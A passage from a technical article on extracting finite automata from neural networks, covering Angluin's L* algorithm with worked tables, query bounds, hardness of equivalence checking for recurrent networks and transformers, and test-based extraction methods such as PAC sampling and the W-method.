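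The different rows of S become the states of the hypothesis. The start state is the row of ε, and a state is accepting if its entry under the empty suffix is 1. From the row of s, the symbol σ leads to the row of sσ. For this to define a DFA, the table needs two properties:

- It must be closed, meaning that the row of every extension also appears as the row of some string in S. Otherwise some transition would lead to a state that doesn't exist yet. L* repairs this by moving the extension into S.
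- It must be consistent, meaning that if two strings in S have the same row, then adding the same symbol to both gives two strings that also share a row. Otherwise one state would have two different transitions on that symbol. L* repairs this by adding a suffix. If the two extensions by σ differ under the suffix e, then σe separates the original strings.

Once the table is closed and consistent, L* proposes the hypothesis. If the teacher returns a counterexample, L* adds it and all its prefixes to S and repairs the table again.

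### A run on "number of a's divisible by three"

Let L be the set of strings over {a, b} in which the number of a's is divisible by three. L* starts with three membership queries:

| part | prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| S | ε | 1 |
| extension | a | 0 |
| extension | b | 1 |

No string in S has the row 0, so the table is not closed. L* moves a into S and queries its two extensions:

| part | prefix | ε |
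|---|---|---|
| S | ε | 1 |
| S | a | 0 |
| extension | b | 1 |
| extension | aa | 0 |
| extension | ab | 0 |

This table is closed and consistent, and it gives a hypothesis with two states, named here after their rows:

| state | next on a | next on b | accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The machine accepts exactly the strings without any a's. Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample aaa, which is in L although the machine rejects it. L* adds aa and aaa to S:

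| part | prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| S | ε | 1 |
| S | a | 0 |
| S | aa | 0 |
| S | aaa | 1 |
| extension | b | 1 |
| extension | ab | 0 |
| extension | aab | 0 |
| extension | aaaa | 0 |
| extension | aaab | 1 |

The table is closed but not consistent. The strings a and aa have the same row, yet one more a turns them into aa, which L excludes, and aaa, which L contains. The suffix a therefore separates them, and L* adds it to E:

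| part | prefix | ε | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | ε | 1 | 0 |
| S | a | 0 | 0 |
| S | aa | 0 | 1 |
| S | aaa | 1 | 0 |
| extension | b | 1 | 0 |
| extension | ab | 0 | 0 |
| extension | aab | 0 | 1 |
| extension | aaaa | 0 | 0 |
| extension | aaab | 1 | 0 |

S now has three different rows, and the table is closed and consistent. The second hypothesis counts a's modulo three:

| state | next on a | next on b | accepting? |
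|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (start) | 00 | 10 | yes |
| 00 | 01 | 00 | no |
| 01 | 10 | 01 | no |

The teacher answers "yes". The whole run used two equivalence queries and the labels of 14 different strings.

### Why L* always ends with the right machine

Let n be the number of states in the minimal DFA for L. Prefixes with different rows belong to different Myhill–Nerode classes, so the table has at most n different rows.

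The proof also needs the fact that a hypothesis agrees with every entry in its table. S contains every prefix of its members, so reading a string s from the table takes the hypothesis to the row of s. The entry under the empty suffix records whether s is in L and determines whether the hypothesis accepts it, so the hypothesis classifies s correctly. For a longer suffix σe, let s₁ be a string in S with the same row as s. Reading σ after s takes the hypothesis to the row of s₁σ. The suffix e is also in E, because L* only adds suffixes by putting a symbol in front of existing ones. If the hypothesis handles e correctly, it therefore accepts sσe exactly when s₁σe is in L. Since s and s₁ have the same row, that is exactly when sσe is in L. The claim follows by induction on suffix length.

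Suppose the teacher rejects a hypothesis H with r states and returns the counterexample w. L* adds w and its prefixes to the table, then repairs the table. The repaired table must have more than r different rows. It has at least r because L* never deletes a column, so strings whose rows differed before still have different rows. If it had exactly r, the strings that represented the old states would still represent all the states. Each transition would also lead to the same representative as before, since two strings that agree in the larger table already agreed in the smaller one. The new hypothesis would therefore be H again. This is impossible because w is now in the table, so the new hypothesis classifies w correctly, while H does not.

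Each counterexample thus adds at least one true Myhill–Nerode class, and there are only n. L* therefore receives at most n − 1 counterexamples and makes at most n equivalence queries, including the one answered "yes". That answer guarantees that the machine accepts exactly L, and since the machine has at most n states, it is the minimal DFA.

The number of membership queries follows from the size of the table. Each repair produces a new row in S, so there are at most n − 1 repairs, and E never has more than n suffixes. S contains at most n strings from the start and the repairs. If the longest counterexample has m symbols, the counterexamples add at most m(n − 1) more. With k symbols in the alphabet, each string in S accounts for k + 1 rows, so the table has at most

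(k + 1) · (n + m(n − 1)) · n

entries. In the example, n and m are 3 and k is 2, so the bound is 81, well above the 14 strings that L* actually needed.

Wißmann points out that Angluin's 1987 paper deliberately gives no formal definitions of teachers and learners. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) supplies these definitions and uses the proof assistant Agda to check a query bound for L#, a later algorithm based on apartness.

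### Searching inside the counterexample

For a 100-state DFA over a two-symbol alphabet, with counterexamples 1,000 symbols long, the bound is about 30 million membership queries. Nearly all of them come from adding every prefix of every counterexample to S. In *Inference of finite automata using homing sequences* (1993), Rivest and Schapire showed that a single suffix of each counterexample is enough, and that binary search can find it.

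The idea is to locate the transition at which the hypothesis goes wrong. Let the hypothesis read the first i symbols of the counterexample, then replace those symbols with the string in S that represents the state it has reached. If i is 0, nothing changes, and a membership query returns the correct label of the counterexample. If i is m, the representative has replaced the whole string, and the query returns the hypothesis's own wrong verdict. Somewhere in between, the answer must change. For the first hypothesis in the example and the counterexample aaa, the answers are:

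| symbols replaced | representative | string queried | in L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε | aaa | yes |
| 1 | a | aaa | yes |
| 2 | a | aa | no |
| 3 | a | a | no |

The answer changes when the learner replaces the second symbol. In the hypothesis, aa and a lead to the same state, but the remaining suffix a distinguishes them. The learner adds aa to S and a to E, and reaches the same three states with a table of seven rows instead of nine.

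Binary search finds the change with about log₂ m queries, or about ten for a counterexample of 1,000 symbols. S never contains two strings with the same row, so the table is always consistent. The total is at most about (k + 1)n² + n log₂ m membership queries, which is 31,000 where Angluin's version may need 30 million. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager write in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* that the most efficient known algorithms still have a bound of this order.

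The drawback of this saving is that E no longer contains every suffix of its members, so a hypothesis can contradict an answer already in the table. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* gives an example in which L contains the strings whose number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The first hypothesis rejects everything, and the counterexample is bbb. The second hypothesis has two states but still rejects everything, so bbb is a counterexample again. A learner should therefore retest old counterexamples before it makes another equivalence query.

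The new suffixes can also be long. A suffix has at most n − 1 symbols in Angluin's version, but one cut from a counterexample can have up to m − 1, and the learner must try it after every prefix in the table. Kruger and colleagues mention the total number of input symbols as another measure of the learner's work, because longer strings make queries slower. Neural networks also take longer to process longer strings.

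Kruger and colleagues prove a lower bound for Mealy machines, which limits how much further a cleverer algorithm could reduce the number of queries. In their hard cases, the learner has to find the targets of about (k − 1)n/2 transitions, each with about n/2 possibilities. Finding one target can take n/2 − 1 ordinary queries or one equivalence query. With 100 states and two symbols, a learner that receives no counterexamples needs at least 2,450 ordinary queries, and each counterexample reduces that minimum by at most 49. The factor kn² is therefore unavoidable, up to a constant, unless the learner makes many equivalence queries.

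### Why membership queries are not enough

Finite testing cannot rule out a larger machine, so a learner with only membership queries needs to know an upper bound on the number of states. Even then, it may need exponentially many queries.

The standard example is a combination lock, a DFA that accepts one secret code of ℓ binary digits and nothing else. It needs only ℓ + 2 states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from 0 to ℓ, and one for failure. Even if the learner knows that the target is such a lock, an adversary can answer "no" to every membership query as long as at least two codes remain possible. Each query rules out at most one code, so the learner needs 2^ℓ − 1 queries in the worst case. For a code of 40 digits, the DFA has 42 states and the learner needs about 1.1 trillion queries. Trying the codes in random order only halves that number on average.

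One equivalence query reveals the lock's code. L* begins by proposing a DFA that rejects every string, and the only possible counterexample is the code. Angluin shows that this depends on being allowed to propose the empty language. If a learner could propose only locks, the teacher could return each proposed code as the counterexample, and the learner would again need 2^ℓ − 1 queries.

Suppose a network accepts a string over {a, b} exactly when the number of a's is divisible by three, except for one unknown string of 40 symbols, on which it gives the opposite answer. Its language is regular and has a DFA of moderate size. But a method that only runs the network on chosen strings must try almost every string of that length to guarantee finding the exception.

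Membership queries can be enough for machines without such hidden parts. Kruger and colleagues present a version of L# that needs no equivalence queries if every pair of different states has a distinguishing suffix of at most h symbols, for a known h. They report that h is often just 1 or 2 in practical applications. For a 40-digit lock, h must be at least 40, because only the full code distinguishes the start state from the failure state. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* instead requires that a random walk of manageable length pass through every state. A 40-digit lock that returns to the start after each wrong digit violates this condition, because a random walk takes about 2.2 trillion steps on average to open it.

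### Why equivalence queries are not enough

A learner with only equivalence queries can propose every DFA in turn until the teacher says "yes", as the University of Warsaw's lecture notes observe. That takes far too long. Angluin proved in 1990 that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all DFAs from equivalence queries alone, even using the counterexample the teacher returns for each wrong proposal.

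Her proof gives the teacher a strategy for choosing counterexamples that reveal almost nothing. Each string consists of n blocks, and each block has two halves of n bits. A target language is defined by one position for each block, and it contains the strings in which the two halves of every block agree in that block's position. With n = 2, the block 0100 has the halves 01 and 00, which agree in the first position but not in the second. Each of the n blocks allows n choices, so there are nⁿ possible targets. Each target has a DFA with 3n² + 2 states, which only has to store one bit per block.

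Suppose the learner proposes a DFA H whose number of states is polynomial in n. The teacher chooses the counterexample as follows:

1. If H rejects some string in which the two halves of every block are identical, the teacher returns that string. Every target contains it, so it rules out none of them.
2. If H accepts all such strings, it must also accept some very different ones. There are 2ⁿ possible first halves, far more than H has states. Some two halves x and y therefore lead H to the same state even though they differ in more than a quarter of their positions. H can't distinguish the block xx from the block yx. Repeating the argument for each block gives a string that H accepts, in which the halves of every block differ in more than n/4 positions.

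The teacher returns this second string as a counterexample that is not in L. A target contains the string only if the chosen position in every block is one of the fewer than 3n/4 positions where the halves agree. The counterexample therefore rules out at most a fraction (3/4)ⁿ of the targets. With n = 100, the targets have 30,002 states, and the strategy works against any hypothesis with up to 400,000 states. The learner would need more than three trillion equivalence queries.

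Membership queries can identify the required positions, which these counterexamples do not reveal. If both halves of every block in a string are identical, flipping one bit in one block produces a string in L unless that bit is in the required position. A learner that knows the form of the targets can find all the required positions with 10,000 such queries, and L* can solve the same problem in polynomial time without knowing the form.

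Angluin's result depends on the learner having to propose reasonably small DFAs. Her 1988 paper describes a "majority vote" strategy for a learner that may propose any set. The learner proposes the set of strings that more than half of the remaining candidates contain, so every counterexample rules out at least half of them. For the 100¹⁰⁰ targets above, 665 such queries are enough. But the first proposal would need a DFA with more than 400,000 states, because with a smaller one the teacher could use the strategy above to choose a counterexample that rules out almost none of the candidates. Angluin extends the impossibility proof to learners that propose nondeterministic automata.

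### The five premises

The theorem about L* has five premises, and a neural network puts each of them in doubt:

1. The target is regular, with n states. Some recurrent networks can count, and if the language is not regular, L* may never stop, as Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, point out.
2. The number n is small. The email network's hypothesis reached 134 states, and Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, still name scaling to larger models, especially ones with many possible inputs, as the main challenge.
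3. Membership answers are correct. A network's persistent errors break this premise if the target is the intended language T.
4. Equivalence answers are exact. A network only classifies single strings, and Weiss and colleagues note that nobody can enumerate its infinite space of real-valued states to compare it with a hypothesis.
5. Counterexamples are short. The shortest one never needs more than 2n − 3 symbols when the hypothesis has fewer than n states, but if a network follows a two-state rule up to length 1,000, every counterexample to the two-state machine has more than 1,000 symbols.

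## Comparing an automaton with a network exactly

Testing alone cannot answer an equivalence query. Having the network's weights provides more information, because they determine its answer to every input. An algorithm can easily compare two DFAs exactly by running them side by side, exploring every pair of states they can reach together, and checking that no pair has one accepting and one rejecting state. Two machines with 100 states each have at most 10,000 such pairs. Whether this works for a network depends on how many states its arithmetic allows.

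### Unlimited precision

Theorists often assume that a recurrent network computes with exact fractions, and a single fraction can hold unlimited information. For example, the network can store a stack of bits as the base-4 digits of one number, so that the stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64. To push a new bit, the network adds the bit to the number and divides the result by 4. Two such stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer. In 1995, Siegelmann and Sontag used this idea to build a network with 886 hidden units that can simulate any Turing machine.

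*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent language models with one layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0, give every string the same probability. The proof starts from the halting problem. Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it ever stops.

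1. Build a network that reads only a's and carries out one step of M per symbol. A signal inside the network is 1 at the step when M halts and 0 at all other steps.
2. Use this signal as the score of the end-of-string token, and give the token a the constant score 0. While the signal is 0, both tokens have probability ½. When M halts, the end-of-string token briefly gets e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and a gets 0.27.
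3. Compare this network with a trivial one that always gives both tokens probability ½. The two are equivalent exactly if M never halts.

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) replaces the trivial network with a single-state probabilistic automaton. At each step, the automaton either stops or reads another *a*, each with probability ½. The comparison is therefore undecidable even for the simplest possible hypothesis. The same holds for weighted automata, a more general class whose transitions carry arbitrary numbers. No algorithm can compute a distance between such a network and an automaton either, since the distance is zero exactly when they are equivalent.

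The construction also applies when the network only accepts or rejects strings. Suppose it accepts a string if every token has probability at least 0.3. If M never halts, the network accepts every string of a's. If M halts after T steps, the next a has probability 0.27, so the network rejects every string longer than T. Its language is regular in both cases, and the hypothesis to check is the one-state DFA that accepts everything. Equivalence queries are therefore undecidable even when N is guaranteed to be regular. A search through all strings would eventually find a counterexample if there is one, but no method can always confirm equivalence when there is none.

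### Approximate comparison of probabilities

Marzouk and de la Higuera show that an algorithm can decide a weaker question, whether some string's probabilities in the two models differ by more than c, if each model's probabilities over all finite strings sum to 1. The algorithm lists strings and compares their probabilities until the listed strings have a total probability of at least 1 − c in each model. Any remaining string has probability at most c in both, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than c. Not every network meets the condition, because some give probability to strings that never end, and Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always detect this.

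No computable function of the network's size limits how long this takes. In the networks that Chen and colleagues build from halting Turing machines, some string with probability at least 0.25 is longer than the machine's running time. The longest running time among halting machines with n states grows faster than any computable function of n.

If the comparison covers only strings up to a given length, the question is decidable but NP-hard. Marzouk and de la Higuera encode a 3-SAT formula with n variables in a probabilistic automaton, so that each string of n bits assigns a truth value to every variable. The automaton gives a string a higher probability when its assignment satisfies more clauses. The network gives all strings of the same length the same probability, so one can tell from the largest difference between the two models' probabilities whether some assignment satisfies every clause.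 The network needs no memory for this, so the proof also covers LSTMs and networks with finite precision.

But the gaps in this proof are extremely small. With 20 variables and the parameter value that Marzouk and de la Higuera suggest for finite precision, the threshold is about 7 in a billion. Large gaps are easy to find. If a string's probabilities differ by more than 1 percentage point, one model gives the string, and therefore each of its prefixes, a probability above 1%. Each model has fewer than 100 such prefixes of any given length, so a search up to length 1,000 examines at most about 200,000 prefixes. For models of long strings, however, finding no large gap is only weak evidence that the models are similar, because they can assign their probability to entirely different strings without giving any of them as much as 1%.

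### Fixed precision

The Turing machine construction fails on a real computer because each push onto the stack adds two binary digits, so a 32-bit number is full after 16 pushes. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) states the resulting bound for recurrent networks. The hidden vector of a network with D hidden units of k bits each can take at most 2ᵏᴰ values, which a DFA can use as its states. For 100 units of 32 bits, the bound is 2³²⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁶³.

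N is then certainly regular, and the important quantity is the size of its minimal DFA. The bound may be much larger than this size, because many vectors may be unreachable or equivalent to one another. For example, if a network recognizes the even-a's language perfectly, its minimal DFA has two states, however many units the network has.

The side-by-side comparison now works in principle. Each pair consists of one 3,200-bit vector and one state of the hypothesis, so a search that recomputes pairs instead of storing them needs only tens of millions of bits of memory. But there can be as many as 2³²⁰⁰ pairs for each state of the hypothesis, so the search may never finish in practice.

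### Small transformers that need enormous automata

The bound for recurrent networks does not apply to transformers, because a transformer keeps vectors for every symbol it has read. In a transformer with unique hard attention, each attention layer scores, for each position, the positions that can be attended to and copies the vector from the one with the highest score. Ties go to the leftmost or rightmost position, depending on the layer. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove in four steps that such a transformer can require an enormous automaton.

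**Checking a counter.** A network can check strings of the form 0000x#0001x#0010x# and so on up to 1111x#, where each x can be any symbol from a small set. At each #, earlier layers have collected the block's four bits. Attention then fetches the previous block's bits from the previous #, and the network checks that the number has gone up by one. The shortest accepted string has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. With n-bit numbers there are 2ⁿ blocks, but the network's size grows only polynomially with n. For n = 20, the shortest accepted string has about 23 million symbols.

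**Checking a grid.** Suppose the counter returns to zero after its highest value and starts again. Each pass is a row of 2ⁿ cells, and the symbol x is the cell's content. To compare a cell with the one above it, the network must look back a whole row. Attention does this by giving each earlier # one point for every counter bit that matches the current cell's. Positions with the same counter value score highest, and the rightmost of these is the cell in the previous row.

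The rows can record successive steps of a Turing machine whose tape has about 2ⁿ cells, and the comparisons between neighbouring cells check that each step follows from the one before. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that counts in binary from 2ⁿ zeros to 2ⁿ ones, which takes at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps. The transformer accepts only complete records of this computation, so its shortest accepted string is at least that long.

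If an automaton with s states accepts any string, it accepts one with fewer than s symbols, because cutting the loops out of an accepting run leaves a shorter accepting run. The shortest string in this transformer's language has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, so an automaton for the language needs more than 2^(2ⁿ) states. That bound is about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10, and it squares each time n increases by one. For n = 12 it exceeds 2³²⁰⁰, the most states a recurrent network with 100 units of 32 bits can have, so no such network can recognize the language either.

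The same grid can hold a tiling puzzle instead of a computation. In this puzzle, tiles must match their neighbours in a grid with 2ⁿ columns and any number of rows. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. A small transformer can accept exactly the solutions, so its language is empty if and only if the puzzle has no solution. Checking whether a transformer is equivalent to even the DFA that rejects every string, which is often the first hypothesis of L*, is therefore EXPSPACE-hard.

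Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether two such transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete. For the upper bound, they translate each transformer into a formula of temporal logic, which describes what must hold at earlier and later positions in a string. The formula is at most exponentially larger than the transformer, and a known algorithm can decide whether any string satisfies it, using memory polynomial in the formula's length. Some problems in EXPSPACE provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so EXPSPACE-complete problems have none either. Unlike the hardness results for learning from examples, this result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or on the security of ciphers.

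### Softmax attention

Practical transformers use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over positions instead of copying from one. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) points out that softmax weights are never exactly zero, so they can only approximate attention that ignores some positions completely. The results for softmax depend on where the network rounds its numbers.

If a transformer rounds everywhere, including inside attention, exact comparison is decidable. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proves that if two such transformers, without positional encodings, accept different languages, they disagree on some string whose length is at most exponential in their size. This rules out the doubly exponential strings of the hard-attention proof. Some comparisons still need strings of exponential length, because a one-layer transformer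 with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings with at least 2ᵖ a's. For p = 32, its shortest accepted string has about 4.3 billion symbols, and its minimal DFA has one more state than that.

Henry and colleagues give an explicit length C such that any two of these transformers that agree on all strings up to length C agree on every string. With their method, C must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the number format can represent, which is 65,536 for 16 bits. Testing every string up to such a length is impossible in practice. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of strings needed by considering only those with a short compressed form, such as a¹⁰⁰⁰ for a thousand a's in a row. They express languages as formulas in a logic equivalent to these transformers. If two formulas define different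 languages, some string with a compressed form of polynomial length belongs to one language but not the other. Testing exponentially many strings is therefore enough, whereas the earlier bound was doubly exponential.

Yang and colleagues show that equivalence is undecidable, even with two layers, if the network computes the averages inside attention exactly but rounds its other numbers. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for two-layer softmax transformers without positional encodings or the masks that normally stop a position from attending to later ones. No algorithm can decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one string.

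Their proof uses averages to multiply. For example, a string with three a's, nine b's and an end marker has 13 positions. Averaging over all positions gives the share of a's, 3/13. The next layer keeps this value at the a's, replaces it with 0 elsewhere, and averages again, which gives 9/169. A similar calculation for the b's gives (9/13) × (1/13), also 9/169. The two results are equal exactly when the number of b's is the square of the number of a's. A transformer can check any polynomial equation in the symbol counts this way, and it accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Deciding whether such a solution exists is Hilbert's tenth problem, which Yuri Matiyasevich proved undecidable in 1970.

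This proof requires precision that grows logarithmically with the length of the string. Real computers use number formats with fixed precision, so the theorem doesn't rule out exact comparison for an actual network. But any method for exact comparison must take rounding into account, because the problem is undecidable for the idealized network, which has no rounding.

### Hand-built worst cases and trained networks

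One can object that nobody trains a network to store a Turing machine's tape or a tiling puzzle, and that ordinary training may never produce such networks, just as it may never produce the hard cases built from ciphers. Bergsträßer and colleagues themselves call the evidence mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact representations.

Some results support the objection. Zetzsche and colleagues discuss the language of strings with an even number of a's and at most k a's. A fixed-precision transformer can recognize this language for any k, but in experiments, trained transformers failed to generalize to longer strings, even for k = 50. They generalized far better on languages with much shorter formulas, such as the strings with more than k a's. Henry and colleagues analyse an idealized learner that draws random weights until the network fits the data. This learner favours simple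 languages because a large network can implement a small one in many ways.

A language that is simple for a transformer can still be hard to compare exactly with an automaton. The rule "more than k a's" has a short formula and is comparatively easy to learn, but its minimal DFA has k + 2 states. The DFA that rejects everything agrees with the rule on every string of up to k symbols, so the shortest counterexample has k + 1 symbols.

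Even if training favours a simple T, an exact comparison has to account for every error in N. Yang and colleagues note that trained transformers may generalize from length 40 to length 500 but always deteriorate at some greater length, even when they have enough layers and precision to express the correct rule. Such errors can make the minimal DFA of N much larger than that of T, as with the network that was right only up to length 20. Trained networks may well be close to small automata without being equivalent to them.

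Experiments on small networks could show whether trained networks come close to the worst case. A recurrent network with four units of 4 bits has at most 65,536 states, few enough to compute its minimal DFA exactly. Researchers could train many such networks on a language with a known DFA, then increase the number of units and bits. If the minimal DFAs of the trained networks grew almost as fast as 2ᵏᴰ, the worst case would be a fair guide to ordinary networks. If they levelled off, exact comparison might be feasible for much larger networks than the theorems suggest. Researchers could also test whether training a transformer on the counter strings of Bergsträßer and colleagues produces a network that checks the counter correctly, and for how many bits.

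Verification tools could also provide evidence about how hard trained transformers are to verify. SAT solvers handle many large formulas even though SAT is NP-complete, and Bergsträßer and colleagues propose trying similar symbolic methods on transformers. They also suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters, because their hardness proof would not apply to those classes. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that researchers have paid little attention to verifying transformers, so the lack of practical tools is weak evidence that trained transformers are hard to verify. Existing extraction methods avoid the problem by using tests instead of an exact comparison.

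## Replacing the equivalence query by tests

Extraction methods replace Angluin's equivalence query by running the hypothesis H and the network on strings and looking for one on which they disagree. They pass any such string to L* as a counterexample, and accept H if they find none. How much we can trust an accepted hypothesis depends on how the method chose the strings.

### Random strings

The simplest method draws strings independently from a fixed distribution D and checks whether H and the network agree on them. If H disagrees with the network with probability greater than ε on a string drawn from D, then the probability that r such strings reveal no disagreement is less than (1 − ε)ʳ ≤ e^(−εr). Chen, Lii and colleagues (2015) compare this to checking a large shipment for defects by inspecting a random sample of items, in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*.

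For a single hypothesis, (1/ε) ln(1/δ) strings would keep this probability below δ. But L* may propose many hypotheses, and every test is another chance to accept a bad one. Angluin's solution is to make each test a little longer than the one before. The i-th test uses

rᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

strings, rounded up. Substituting rᵢ for r in e^(−εr) gives δ/2ⁱ, so the i-th test passes a hypothesis with an error above ε with probability at most δ/2ⁱ. Over all tests, these probabilities add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method therefore never accepts a hypothesis with an error above ε, which is a PAC guarantee.

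For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test needs 369 strings, the tenth 993 and the hundredth 7,232. L* makes at most n equivalence queries for an n-state target, so a 100-state target requires at most about 380,000 random strings in total. Some other learners need more of these strings than L* does. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) note that KV, an alternative to L*, always needs n rounds to learn an n-state DFA, while L* finishes in fewer.

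Each test needs fresh strings, because the learner has already adapted H to the results of earlier tests. But the calculation doesn't depend on how the learner arrived at H. The learner can therefore search for counterexamples by any method and use the random sample only as a final check.

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, applied PAC learning to neural networks. Their algorithm needs only the network's accept-or-reject outputs on strings, so it works with any architecture. The PAC guarantee applies to the network's language N, including any mistakes the network makes.

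### A guarantee for one distribution only

Suppose a network accepts a string exactly when it has at most 20 symbols and an even number of a's. The first hypothesis H of L* is the two-state machine that accepts every string with an even number of a's. Let D build a string by stopping with probability 0.4 before each symbol and otherwise adding an a or a b with equal probability. The string is longer than 20 symbols with probability 0.6²¹, about 2.2 in 100,000. H is wrong when such a string has an even number of a's, which happens half the time, so its error under D is about 1.1 in 100,000.

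H passes the test of 369 strings with probability 99.6%, and L* then stops. The tester would need about 273,000 strings to find a counterexample with probability 95%. H is wrong on half of all long strings, but it satisfies the guarantee because its error under D is about 900 times smaller than the permitted 1%.

Now suppose the network's users enter longer strings, which stop with probability 0.1 before each symbol. They average 9 symbols instead of 1.5, and H is wrong on 5.5% of them. A test of 369 strings from this distribution would almost certainly have exposed the error.

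If the error under D is at most ε, then it is at most cε under any distribution that gives no string more than c times its probability under D. No such c exists in this example, because a string of n symbols is 0.25 × 1.5ⁿ times as likely among the users' strings as under D, and this ratio grows without limit.

One response is to choose a distribution that produces rare cases more often. Chen, Lii and colleagues apply PAC learning to ordinary software, where a program might take a branch only if two 64-bit integers are both zero. Uniformly random inputs reach that branch with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so they sample with a testing tool that steers the program into unexplored branches. The same formula applies, but the guarantee now describes what the tool would find if run again. It doesn't give the error rate on users' inputs.

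The choice of distribution matters most when errors are rare but serious. Mayr, Visca and Yovine, in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use PAC learning to check whether a network satisfies a given property. Their learner directly learns the set of strings that the network accepts but the property forbids. If it returns the empty set, violations probably make up at most a fraction ε of the strings drawn from D, but they may still be common among strings that D rarely produces.

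### Testing with a bound on the number of states

Vasilevskii and Chow, working in the 1970s, assumed a bound on the number of states instead of a distribution. Their W-method is guaranteed to find an error if there is one, provided that the target has at most k more states than H. Each test string has three parts:

1. a prefix that leads H to one of its states, either alone or followed by one more symbol;
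2. any string of up to k symbols;
3. a suffix from a set W, which contains the empty suffix and enough others to distinguish every pair of states in H.

To see why these tests are enough, suppose H is a minimal DFA with n states and the network agrees with H on every test. If we choose one prefix for each state of H, the suffixes in W give these n prefixes different rows in H, and therefore also in the network. W thus sorts the network's states into at least n groups.

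Adding one more symbol to the front of the suffixes either splits some group or shows that longer suffixes cannot split any group, in which case each group is a single state. The network has at most n + k states, so at most k rounds of splitting are possible. The second and third parts of the tests together therefore distinguish all of the network's states.

We still have to check the transitions. Let s be the chosen prefix for some state of H, and let t be the chosen prefix for the state that H reaches from that state on the symbol σ. The network agrees with H after both sσ and t, so no test suffix separates sσ from t, and both must lead to the same state of the network. This holds for every state and symbol, so the network has the same transitions as H and accepts the same language.

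Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, notes that the number of tests grows exponentially, which often makes the method infeasible. An alphabet of |Σ| symbols gives |Σ|ᵏ middle parts of length k. In the example, H has two states and the network's minimal DFA has 41, so k is 39 and there are 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, middle parts of length 39. The number grows faster with a larger alphabet. The email network has 38 symbols, so k = 5 already gives 79 million middle parts.

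No cleverer set of tests can avoid exponential growth, because the extra states might form a combination lock.

A smaller k can still find an error by luck. With k = 18, no test in the example is longer than 20 symbols, so H passes. With k = 19, the tests reach 21 symbols and expose the error, but this can require up to 3.1 million strings. A tester who doesn't know where the network fails has no reason to choose 19 over 18.

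The single string b²¹ exposes the same error. If L* receives it as a counterexample and adds all its prefixes to the table, the next hypothesis has 23 states instead of two. For networks, researchers therefore give up completeness and try to find such strings quickly.

### Searching with the network's hidden states

Weiss and colleagues use a recurrent network's hidden vectors to look for counterexamples. They divide the space of vectors into regions and treat each region as a state, which gives a second, rough automaton for the network. They explore this automaton and H side by side, and run the network on any string where the two disagree. If H is wrong, the string is a counterexample; otherwise, they split a region of the rough automaton and continue. They accept H when the two automata agree, but they point out that this doesn't prove H equivalent to the network.

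They compared this search with random sampling on balanced brackets, using an alphabet of two brackets and 26 letters. A DFA can check brackets only up to a fixed depth, so a good search should push L* to ever greater depths. They trained two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, on about 44,600 strings with brackets nested up to 11 deep. Both classified every training string correctly and scored at least 99.9% on test strings. Each extraction had 400 seconds:

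| network | search for counterexamples | greatest depth learned | agreement with the network on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | hidden states | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | hidden states | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random | 3 | 94.19% |

The random search tried up to 1,000 strings of each length, shortest first. It did poorly because nested brackets are rare in random strings. The probability that a random four-symbol string is (()) is 1 in 614,656, and the probability that a random 16-symbol string is eight nested pairs is about 1 in 10²³. On the LSTM, the random search took almost four minutes to find its third and last counterexample. The search through hidden states took at most 14 seconds to find each of its counterexamples.

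Near the end of the GRU run, the search through hidden states found an unbalanced string that the network accepts. The test score had not revealed such errors. Weiss and colleagues drew the test strings uniformly at random, so hardly any contained deeply nested brackets, and the test, like the random search, was likely to miss errors on such strings.

On the email network, random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond an example the researchers had supplied. It therefore missed 25.net and the other errors that the search through hidden states found. Weiss and colleagues report that they often found simple errors in networks that scored perfectly on large test sets.

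Random sampling does better on languages without such rare strings. The Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark since 1982, are seven languages over {0, 1} that each need at most five states. With up to 1,000 random strings per equivalence query, L* recovered all seven from networks trained on them. This took about ten seconds per language, compared with less than one second for the search through hidden states.

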